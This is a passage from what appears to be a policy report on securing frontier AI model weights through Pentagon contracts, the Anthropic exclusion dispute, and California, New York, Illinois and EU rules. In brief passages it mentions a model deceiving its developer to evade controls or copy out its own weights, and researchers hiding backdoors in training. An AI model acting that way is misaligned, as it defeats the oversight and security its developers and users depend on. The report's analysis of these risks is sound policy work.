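On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, if necessary before all its judges. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to any government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed panel rulings that favored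 the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on November 20.

### If the quarrel had been about security

Nobody in this dispute accused Anthropic of securing its models poorly, and Hegseth did not describe the models as insecure or compromised at the February meeting. But canceling the contracts would normally have ended most of the security duties in them.

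Anthropic still had its clusters, staff and unreleased models after the Pentagon began to cut ties. About a month later, on April 7, Anthropic announced that it would deploy its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. A thief would probably have wanted Mythos more than the older models that the Pentagon was removing. The canceled contracts could not give the Pentagon a say in how Anthropic protected its next model, whatever they had required.

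Winning in court would not restore a contractual security duty either. Lin's March order expressly left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers. A judge can strike down an unlawful penalty but cannot keep a security clause in force when neither side has to continue the sale. A statutory fine, by contrast, applies whether or not the government is the developer's customer.

If the Pentagon asked Harrow to vet every researcher who could copy its next model's weights, Harrow could decline and, like Amodei, offer to help the Pentagon switch to a competitor. The Pentagon could then drop the demand, buy elsewhere or try to exclude Harrow from defense work. None of these responses would make Harrow's weights safer if it still refused.

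The dispute also bears on sabotage. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a model on the Pentagon's systems does not change by itself and that Anthropic cannot alter it remotely. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before anyone uses it. The government still worried that Anthropic might secretly change a model's behavior before delivery. A foreign agent among a developer's researchers might do the same without the developer's knowledge. Excluding Anthropic protected the Pentagon against one company's choices but did not show who could tamper with training at its other suppliers.

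A right to inspect the training process or test models more thoroughly would have addressed that concern more directly. Section 3252 allows an exclusion only when less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and Lin found nothing in the record showing which alternatives officials had considered.

If the D.C. Circuit's reading survives, the Pentagon might be able to use section 4713 to enforce security. Since a supplier's motives do not matter on that reading, the secretary could perhaps exclude a well-meaning developer whose carelessness left its training data open to tampering. The section would be harder to use over stolen weights, since a theft does not disrupt the Pentagon's system. In either case, the secretary could stop buying from the developer but could not make it improve its security.

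### The case for exclusion as a strong sanction

The 0.2 percent figure may badly understate the Pentagon's leverage, because Anthropic stood to lose far more than its award. The company told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most the award could bring in a year.

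Some of the damage was immediate. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defense. In April, the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but the court also called the financial risk "relatively contained".

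A developer that watched this happen might well accept a security clause it disliked. It would also have less reason to resist on principle than Anthropic did. Anthropic regarded its two restrictions as essential to its founding purpose, whereas every developer already wants to protect its weights from theft and would mostly object to the cost and delay of a security clause.

However, Anthropic had an interest in giving the court a high estimate of its losses, and much of the predicted loss came from the ban on all business with defense contractors. At the summary judgment hearing, a Justice Department lawyer described that ban as "no longer in case", according to notes published by Lawfare. The remaining exclusion affects only contractors' work for the Pentagon. Anthropic's run rate still rose above $47 billion by May, but this is weak evidence that exclusion is harmless, because Lin had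 blocked the widest measures in March.

The sanction also failed to change Anthropic's position and was awkward for the government to apply. Hegseth wanted up to six more months of service from a company he had just called a security risk. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and according to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency had begun using it.

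The threat of exclusion is therefore likely to work best when a developer depends heavily on federal customers or when the required measures cost little. It is less likely to persuade a company that can replace the lost sales to adopt expensive protection for unreleased models.

### Security reports and questions from Congress

Congress needs to know about security failures to judge whether contract duties are working. On November 20, 2026, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers, President Trump signed Executive Order 14438, which may make this harder. According to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026), contractors and subcontractors must immediately tell the White House and their contracting agency about any congressional request concerning their communications or work with the executive branch. They must also follow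 instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers protected by executive privilege, the president's power to keep some executive branch information confidential. If a contractor disobeys, agencies must consider termination, suspension or debarment.

The order's wording is broad enough to cover security reports, though security does not appear to have been its target. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026) links the order to Democrats' planned investigations into government contracts, including those with companies connected to Trump's family.

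Suppose an intruder copies the tuned weights behind Harrow's Pentagon chatbot, Harrow reports the theft within 72 hours, and a Senate committee asks for a copy of the report. Under the executive order, Harrow would have to notify the White House before answering and might be told to withhold the report. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Coordinate with the White House* adds that the order appears to cover information in a contractor's own records, even without a subpoena. A claim of privilege over Harrow's server logs would be weak, because logs are not advice to the president. But the order sets no detailed procedure for resolving a dispute over privilege and no time limit for the White House's review. If the committee issued a subpoena, Harrow could risk being held in contempt if it withheld the report and losing its contracts if it handed the report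 over.

A theft from the cluster that trains Harrow's next model might fall outside the order today, because Harrow does no government work there. If S. 4656 made Harrow report that theft to the Pentagon, the report would be a communication with the executive branch. Under a wider reporting duty, the Pentagon could learn more, but the White House could also gain more control over what the developer tells Congress.

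A bill can avoid part of this problem by putting a duty on the Pentagon. S. 5601 would require the secretary to pass the most urgent notices to the armed services committees, and an executive order cannot cancel a statutory duty. The committees might still struggle to check the secretary's account against the developer's.

Employees can also report violations. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* notes that the order leaves existing whistleblower laws in force. An engineer who reasonably believed that Harrow had broken a regulation related to its defense contract could tell a member of Congress, and Harrow could not lawfully dismiss her for it. These laws do not apply to elements of the intelligence community. They also refer to contracts and grants, so an engineer who worked only on an OT might find it harder to claim their protection.

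The order does not define "federal contractor", so it is unclear whether the order covers a developer whose only federal agreement is an OT. National Law Review expects the requirements to reach companies through new contract clauses, which the Pentagon would have to negotiate into an OT. The White House budget office must issue guidance but has no deadline.

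## Whether contract duties spread to the whole company and the industry

A security clause binds only the developer that signs it, but it could lead that developer to change how it protects its other models, and competitors might then do the same. If this happened reliably, the Pentagon could achieve much of what a statute would. But a developer can instead build a separate environment for the Pentagon and leave security in the rest of the company unchanged.

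### The argument for spillover

Citing the size of the Pentagon's purchases, Crowell & Moring expect section 1513 to significantly affect AI security in the general market and think it may help create de facto standards beyond the national security sector. Their argument depends on the assumptions that suppliers would rather meet one strict standard everywhere than run two systems, and that other customers would come to expect the stricter standard.

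Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that pushed for section 1513, argues that the requirements give vendors a market incentive to design security into their products. If so, even a fairly small customer could improve security for others, because a developer that designs a safer way to store weights has little reason to remove it for other customers. Neither organization offers evidence from AI, and there could hardly be any yet, because section 1513 doesn't bind suppliers until the Pentagon acts.

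The argument from size is weak for frontier developers, since Anthropic's 2025 award was worth at most about 0.2 percent of its later revenue. It is stronger for large defense contractors, which could pass the requirements on to the developers whose models they use. Redspin's summer 2026 survey of defense contractors suggests that companies can keep imposing such requirements after the government suspends the underlying rule. After the Pentagon suspended third-party CMMC assessments, only 23.3 percent of prime contractors said they were relaxing the matching requirements for subcontractors, MeriTalk reports, and 39.5 percent were still deciding. Of all respondents, 78.2 percent were still working toward certification or already had it. But the respondents all handle government information and may expect the rule to return, so the survey is weak evidence about companies outside defense.

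The effect would also depend on how strict the Pentagon's framework is. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite the phrase "speed wins" in Defense Secretary Hegseth's January 9 AI strategy memo as a sign of how the Pentagon will weigh security against delay. If the framework required less than frontier developers already do, it could spread through the industry without making any model weights safer.

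### A separate environment for government work

CMMC assesses systems rather than whole companies, so contractors have reason to keep government information in an enclave, a closed-off part of the network. This can save a small company a lot of money. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* cites a Small Business Administration estimate of $593,800 for each third-party certification.

The Army even pays for enclaves through a pilot program called Next-Gen Commercial Operations in Defended Enclaves, which helps small contractors meet NIST SP 800-171 and CMMC. In May 2026 it chose eight companies to compete for work under the program. The program could cost up to $49 million over five years and support up to 1,000 organizations at first, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Summit 7 Reaches Milestone* (2026), which relies on one of the eight companies for that number. Some contractors go further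 and keep no sensitive Pentagon information on their own networks. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) dropped some companies from its sample because they kept such information only on government-provided networks.

AI developers also sell separate government products, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 for agencies to run in their own Microsoft cloud environments. These products show that a developer can separate its government service from its public one, but not whether either company also changed the security of its training clusters.

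A bill of $593,800 would be small for a frontier developer, but strict controls on its research cluster could slow down hundreds of engineers. Keeping defense work in a separate enclave lets the developer accept the Pentagon's terms without that delay.

### When separation fails

Harrow, the hypothetical developer with a $15 million Pentagon contract, can easily isolate the servers that run the Pentagon's chatbot. If the contract protects only those servers and the conversations on them, Harrow doesn't have to secure anything else. But if the contract protects the original model, which Harrow's public chatbot also uses, Harrow would have to secure the model outside those servers too.

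Harrow would then have to protect every copy, train a different model for the Pentagon, or turn down the contract. Training a second frontier model would cost far more than the contract is worth. Protecting every copy would mean securing the commercial servers, the backups, the servers of any cloud company that hosts the model, and the copies that researchers use. If some of those copies are on the cluster that trains Harrow's next model, the new controls would protect that model too, even though it isn't in the contract. Harrow could avoid this by moving the current model's weights off the cluster, but that would slow down researchers, who often use the current model to write training data for the next one or to compare results.

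A duty to prevent sabotage is even harder to confine to an enclave. If a malicious researcher inserts a backdoor during training, the weights Harrow copies into the Pentagon's enclave will contain it. Harrow can test the model before delivery, but its tests may miss a well-hidden backdoor. To give the Pentagon real assurance, Harrow would have to control who can change the training code and data, and those controls would also benefit its commercial customers.

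Shared staff have a weaker effect. When Harrow vets an engineer for Pentagon work, it also reduces the risk in her other work. But a few cleared engineers can run a finished model without the help of the many researchers who built it, so those researchers may not need vetting. Vetting would spread much further if the contract covered everyone who can copy or change the original weights.

### How far procurement power extends

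The government could require company-wide security in every federal contract instead of waiting for spillover. President Biden tried something similar with Covid-19 vaccination in September 2021. Executive Order 14042 required agencies to put a clause in most new contracts obliging contractors to follow workplace safety guidance. The guidance required vaccination for employees who worked on or in connection with a covered contract, and for anyone who shared a workplace with them, including people who did no government work. Seven states and a construction trade association challenged the order in Georgia, and other plaintiffs sued elsewhere.

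The government relied on the Procurement Act of 1949, which lets the president set policies to carry out the act. It argued that vaccination would reduce absences and so make federal contracting more efficient. The Eleventh Circuit's *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022) held that the vaccine mandate probably exceeded the president's authority. The court reasoned that the act lets a president direct how officials use the powers Congress gave them, but that its stated purpose of an "economical and efficient system" does not create new powers. Agencies can set requirements for what they buy, but they can add restrictive conditions only where their needs require it or the law authorizes it. The court found that a health rule for almost every contractor, whatever the project, went too far beyond this authority, and it wanted clear authorization from Congress for a measure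 of such importance.

This ruling was preliminary, and the court also narrowed the lower court's nationwide injunction, as *Court Partially Lifts Nationwide Injunction of EO 14042 Contractor Vaccination Requirements* (2022) explains. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits also ruled against the mandate at the preliminary stage. The Ninth Circuit sided with the government in April 2023, but Biden revoked the order the next month and the court later vacated its decision as moot. The Supreme Court never settled the question.

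Courts in Washington, D.C., have been more permissive. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order making contractors follow wage and price standards because the order had a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency. The Eleventh Circuit rejected that test, and noted that the D.C. Circuit had called it lenient enough to uphold an order that might raise procurement costs. A presidential order requiring all federal contractors to protect their AI models would therefore be more likely to survive a challenge in the D.C. Circuit than in the Eleventh.

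Section 1513 puts the Pentagon in a stronger position. The Eleventh Circuit contrasted the vaccine mandate with laws in which Congress had expressly used procurement to pursue a particular policy, such as minimum pay under service contracts. Its examples included 41 U.S.C. 4713, the supply chain law that the Pentagon later used against Anthropic. Section 1513 is a similar law because Congress told the secretary to impose security requirements on AI suppliers, so he would not need to argue that safer weights make procurement more efficient.

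The section's text would still limit him. Even on the broad reading of "acquired", it gives him no clear basis for regulating a model the Pentagon has not acquired, or for vetting employees who work on unrelated products. If he imposed such rules on every supplier, a developer could object much as the states did to the vaccine mandate. The section also gives civilian agencies no power.

The vaccine cases are less relevant to a term that one developer negotiates. Harrow could agree to protect its next model in exchange for a larger award, and it would then have little reason to sue over that promise. The Eleventh Circuit also did not consider other-transaction agreements.

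### How well contractors meet the duties they already have

A duty is unlikely to improve security elsewhere if contractors neglect it on the systems it covers. For its 2019 audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with Pentagon contracts worth at least $1 million. It dropped 17 for reasons such as expired contracts or contracts that involved no controlled unclassified information (CUI), and found deficiencies at the other nine. Some did not enforce strong passwords or fix known vulnerabilities. Pentagon contracting offices had no process for checking that contractors used the minimum security controls, and did not always know which contracts involved CUI.

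Later audits found similar problems. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) reviews five audits of 29 contractors from 2018 to 2023. In four of the five, auditors found that some contractors did not enforce strong passwords or multifactor login, and that some were slow to find or fix vulnerabilities. The audits made 116 recommendations to contracting officials. In October 2023, 24 recommendations on the officials' oversight of contractors were still open, some after four years.

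One of the five concerned AI. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) examined four Pentagon components and two contractors and found that they did not consistently apply basic controls to AI projects. One of these controls was reviewing networks for unusual activity, which is how a developer might notice someone copying its weights.

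These figures do not give a failure rate for contractors in general, because the 2019 sample was not statistical and the other audits looked at only a few companies each. They are even less informative about OpenAI or Google, which have large security teams and valuable property of their own to protect. The auditors' finding about the Pentagon is more relevant, since the same department would have to check compliance with section 1513. The department has since suspended third-party CMMC assessments. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors doubt their own self-assessments even as the scores reach a record high.

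### Green buildings in California

The best-measured example of spillover comes from construction. Some California cities required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a private rating scheme for green buildings. These rules did not bind private developers. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) examined whether private developers in those cities nevertheless registered more buildings for LEED certification.

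The data covered 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities with green purchasing rules were larger, richer and more environmentally minded than the others, so Simcoe and Toffel compared 26 of them with 180 cities that had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Prius cars. They used the Prius share as a sign of environmental preferences. They also compared 80 cities that bordered a city with a green building policy to 291 similar cities that did not.

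| Result | Cities with a purchasing rule | Bordering cities |
|---|---|---|
| Extra private LEED registrations for each year of the policy | 2.1 (reported as a 30% increase) | 0.15 (12%) |
| Extra LEED-accredited professionals for each year of the policy | 9.2 (22%), weaker statistical evidence | 0.7 (10%) |
| Change in trend after the policy began, for both measures | Upward, but not statistically significant | Upward and significant |

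The last row compares cities over time, which better rules out lasting differences between them. For the cities with purchasing rules, the result in that row could be due to chance. In the bordering cities, the number of accredited professionals was already growing unusually fast before the policies began, so the policies may not explain all of the later growth. The study also counted registrations, which declare an intention to build to the standard, rather than completed green buildings.

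Simcoe and Toffel think the rules helped break a deadlock. Developers were reluctant to build green without trained architects and contractors, who were reluctant to train without customers. City projects gave architects and contractors guaranteed work, and private developers could then hire those who had trained. The effect was no larger in greener cities, which counts against the idea that the rules simply made people aware of LEED. The study did not test the deadlock explanation directly.

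### What carries over to frontier AI

Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result where the government buys only a small share of the product, where buyers gain little directly from the investment, or where the standard is already mature. The first warning clearly applies to frontier AI. The Pentagon provides a tiny part of a frontier developer's income, while governments paid for 26 percent of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, according to a figure cited in the study.

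The other two conditions are more favorable. LEED was still becoming established during the study, and the AI industry has no settled standard for protecting model weights, so the Pentagon's framework could give developers and their suppliers one to agree on. Developers also benefit directly from keeping their weights away from rivals. But if a hostile government steals a dangerous model, some of the harm falls on others, so developers may still spend too little on security.

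Contract duties may be most likely to spread through suppliers. If the Pentagon paid a cloud company to build servers that made model weights very hard to copy, the company could rent the same kind of server to every developer. A small government order might be enough to start this, since a few cloud companies host much of the industry. Such an order would do less to spread measures that developers have to take themselves, such as limiting which researchers can see a new training method.

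Commercial customers are unlikely to press AI developers as hard as tenants press builders. The study cites research that found rents 3 to 5 percent higher in LEED-certified buildings, but those buildings can display a plaque in the lobby, while a chatbot's users cannot see who has access to its weights. A trustworthy certificate could help, but the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, has said that compliance is only a check at one point in time and "doesn't equal security", according to MeriTalk. Simcoe and Toffel also note that a fixed standard can lead suppliers who would have done more to settle just above the minimum.

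An average effect is less useful here because there are so few developers. Across hundreds of cities, a 30 percent increase means many more green buildings, and each can save energy regardless of the others. With five frontier developers, the outcome depends on a few executives' decisions. If four developers adopted the Pentagon's standard and the fifth did not, a thief who wanted any frontier model could target the fifth.

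## State and European laws already in force or enacted

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier developers, and the European Union's AI Act applies to many of the same companies. The state laws require large developers to publish and follow a plan for protecting their model weights. The EU law requires "adequate" protection regardless of what the developer has promised. The three states generally do not require a developer to report stolen weights unless the theft leads to death or injury.

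### Whom California's SB 53 binds

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that much computing. The law therefore applies from the start of training. Later work on the model, such as fine-tuning, also counts toward the threshold, so a developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25 has crossed it.

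SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to plan for the security of their weights. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $3 billion from investors, a model well above the threshold and no sales would not count as large. It would have to publish a short transparency report when it offered the model to others, report certain incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would not need a plan for securing its weights, although they might be just as attractive to thieves. SB 53's civil penalty also applies only to large frontier developers, so the start-up would not risk that penalty by ignoring its lighter duties.

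Cloud companies have no duties under SB 53 unless they train frontier models themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's matching definition also excludes companies that only host or use other developers' models. A developer that keeps its weights on rented servers has to secure them through its agreement with the host.

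A fixed computing threshold will also cover less over time if training methods keep improving. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations using 10^26 a year later, and the law would not cover the later model because it applies only above 10^26. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

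### Describing security practices and following them

A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, most of them about assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. One subject is the practices that protect unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers sabotage and malicious employees as well as outside thieves, but not training methods, code or data.

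SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection. The developer chooses its own controls, and the state can penalize it for breaking its own rules, whereas a contractor under the Pentagon's clauses falls short if it omits a single requirement of NIST SP 800-171. Harrow, the hypothetical developer with $900 million in revenue, exceeds both thresholds, and its case shows how much the wording of a developer's rules matters. In each row below, one engineer copies the next model's weights without asking anyone.

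| Harrow's published framework | Has Harrow broken SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Two people must approve every copy of the weights | Yes |
| Harrow uses "appropriate" access controls | Hard to prove |
| Any researcher may copy the weights | No |
| No mention of weights | Yes, because the framework omits a required subject |

If the law itself required two approvals, Harrow would be in breach in every row. SB 53 instead gives Harrow's lawyers a reason to prefer vague language, since a precise promise is easier to break. Harrow can also weaken a promise that proves inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. However, SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except those that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

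This approach spared legislators from inventing a standard for protecting weights, which might have aged badly. The legislature also found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 made those promises legally binding and required every other large developer to make its own. Customers and journalists can then compare these promises. A bill analysis from the California Legislature calls this "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

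Transparency works less well for security than for most of the other subjects, because a detailed account of Harrow's defenses would help a thief. SB 53 therefore lets a developer redact whatever it must to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years, but it does not have to send that text to the state. An outsider may learn that Harrow has a policy on copying weights but not what the policy is.

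The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. According to the same legislative analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million. For Harrow, $1 million is about 0.1 percent of a year's revenue, and strict controls on its research cluster could easily cost more. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so 50 unauthorized copies could count as one violation or 50.

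### Which weights are "unreleased"?

SB 53 does not define "unreleased model weights." The phrase could refer only to the weights of a model that the developer has not yet offered to anyone, or to any weights that the developer has not published for download, which would include the weights behind Harrow's public chatbot.

The wider meaning fits the text better. "Model weight" is a defined term, so "unreleased" seems to describe the weights rather than the model. The drafters usually wrote "deploy" when they meant offering a model to outsiders. However, they also required a transparency report to give a model's "release date", which uses "release" in the narrower sense. If a court adopted the narrower meaning, Harrow's framework could leave out the current model, including every copy in the commercial service.

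On either meaning, the framework has to cover the weights of Harrow's next model, which the Pentagon's standard safeguarding clauses leave out.

### Thefts that nobody has to report

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. SB 53 lists four kinds of incident:

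- unauthorized access to, or modification or theft of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from certain actions by a frontier model;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior.

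An ordinary theft of weights fits none of these. If a foreign rival copied Harrow's next model and used it to build a better product, Harrow would not have to tell California, because nobody would be injured. If criminals used the stolen copy in an attack a year later, Harrow would have to report the theft once it discovered the connection, but it might never discover it. Harrow might have to report a model that deceived it in order to copy out its own weights, even if nobody was hurt, but it would not have to report an employee who did the same.

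The state might still hear about a theft from an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, which it defines more widely for this purpose to include weight thefts that cause damage to or loss of property. An engineer who guards the weights would probably qualify. If the theft succeeded because Harrow had ignored its own two-person rule, she could report the violation to the attorney general, and Harrow could not lawfully retaliate. If Harrow had followed its framework and the theft happened anyway, then to be protected she would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

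### When a federal contract conflicts with SB 53

California's SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. A Pentagon contract could therefore displace part of the law for the developer that signed it.

The word "strictly" narrows the exception. If the Pentagon forbade Harrow to reveal how it protected a classified system, Harrow could probably comply with both the contract and California law by redacting that passage from its framework. A contract with weaker security terms than the framework would not conflict either, since Harrow could meet the stricter terms. If the contract barred Harrow from telling any state official about an incident that California required it to report, the two would conflict and the contract would prevail.

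SB 53 is less clear about which agreements count. It does not specify whether a "contract" includes an other-transaction agreement. OpenAI and Google signed their 2025 Pentagon agreements through companies that handle government business, and a court might have to decide whether such a company is itself a frontier developer. A reseller's federal contract would not qualify on the plain wording, because the developer is not a party to it.

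### New York's RAISE Act after its amendment

New York first passed a stricter law than the one that will take effect. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 called for a safety and security protocol with "reasonable" administrative, technical and physical cybersecurity protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Under that version, the state could have argued that a developer's protections were unreasonable even if the developer had followed its protocol.

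On March 27, 2026, Hochul signed a rewrite that she had negotiated with lawmakers, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the reasonableness standard with California's approach. It uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and almost the same clause on unreleased weights. One difference is that New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" them. This gives New York a better argument against a framework that promises only "appropriate" controls.

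New York gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The period begins when the developer determines, or has enough information to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred. The shorter deadline does little about stolen weights, because New York also requires developers to report thefts only if they result in death or bodily injury. An early 2025 State Senate version of the bill would have counted the theft, accidental release or "escape" of weights as a safety incident if there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt.

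The final law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer it. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must renew it at least every two years. A privately held developer has to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more. The office could learn of a foreign investor this way, but the act, unlike the ownership review for classified work, gives it no power to limit that investor's influence.

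The office can write rules to implement the act and can consider extra reporting or publication requirements. It could use this power to require developers to submit their frameworks, and perhaps to ask for more information after an incident. The act does not expressly let the office set a minimum standard for protecting model weights.

A large developer can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Operating without a current disclosure statement can cost another $1,000 a day.

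### Illinois adds an annual audit

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, has the same thresholds and clause on unreleased weights, and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. It also requires an annual audit, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Parts of the law take effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

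The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version Pritzker signed, gives the details of the audit. The developer must hire an outside auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. However, the developer chooses its auditor and can choose another the next year, so an auditor that wants to keep a client has some reason to be lenient.

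Audits could improve security in practice, because the auditor can see the unredacted framework and whatever else it reasonably needs. The auditor must assess Harrow's internal controls in detail. If Harrow promises that two people approve every copy of the weights, the auditor could compare the approval records with the server logs. Without an audit, a court might learn about a neglected control only after a theft.

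But the main task is to judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which requires only that the developer have and follow a framework covering the listed subjects. An auditor could truthfully report that Harrow had followed a weak rule all year. The law also requires experience with experts in frontier model safety, but does not mention expertise in information security. A team skilled at testing whether a chatbot helps with biological weapons may not notice a badly configured server.

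The audit creates a small security risk because it gives outsiders access to descriptions of the developer's defenses. The bill lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read documents on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can request access to the report, but the bill allows redactions there too. The section on weights is likely to be among the most heavily redacted, so the officials who enforce the law may know less about Harrow's security than its paid auditor does.

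Illinois's penalties match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) confirms these amounts for the signed law. Failing to hire an auditor is itself a violation.

Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws a de facto national standard because developers deploy their models nationwide. Unless federal law pre-empts these laws, a developer will probably publish one framework for all three states. An Illinois auditor who found that the developer had broken a promise about model weights in that shared framework would also have found evidence of a violation in California and New York.

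### California's unfinished debate about auditors

California considered audits before Illinois adopted them. An earlier version of SB 53 required annual third-party audits from 2030. The delay was meant to give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Illinois is giving auditors two years less. California's final act only requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk.

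Two other California bills dealt with outside checks on AI developers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would have given a developer a defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage caused by the model. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct, including their independence. Lawmakers may have changed either bill since then.

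Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 set a security standard for model weights. Certification under SB 813 could have encouraged better security if the certifying organization had demanded it, but the legal protection it promised concerned harm to other people, and the first victim of weight theft is usually the developer. AB 1405 would have made auditors more trustworthy but would not have required any frontier developer to hire one, so it would have been more useful alongside a law like Illinois's.

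### State enforcement so far

New York has prepared most visibly for enforcement. Its new office, DIGIT, opened a registration portal before the RAISE Act's start date, and Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large frontier developers must register by January 1. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against a company that did not register, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

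The state has also set up a $55 million research center at Binghamton University to independently evaluate the safety and security of advanced AI systems. The center will help DIGIT review the frameworks that developers submit. Its staff could compare what different companies say about protecting weights and point out unusually vague or weak passages. That might embarrass a developer into improving, even if the attorney general had no violation to take to court.

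Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalty. Starting in 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incident reports it has reviewed, without naming companies. The summary could show how rarely the reporting duty applies to stolen weights.

The states' reporting duties may eventually merge with a federal one, because all three laws let a developer meet them by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that a state agency has approved as equivalent or stricter. New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole act, but only if the substitute also required independent audits.

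### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*. This is a duty to achieve a result, so Harrow could follow every rule in its own framework and still fall short if the rules were too weak. Because the duty includes physical infrastructure, it also covers places such as the data centers where the model runs.

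"Adequate" is vague, but the act's Recital 115, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation without creating duties, offers some help. It mentions model theft, accidental leaks and unauthorized access, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. Unlike SB 53, the EU text thus refers to a developer's methods as well as its weights.

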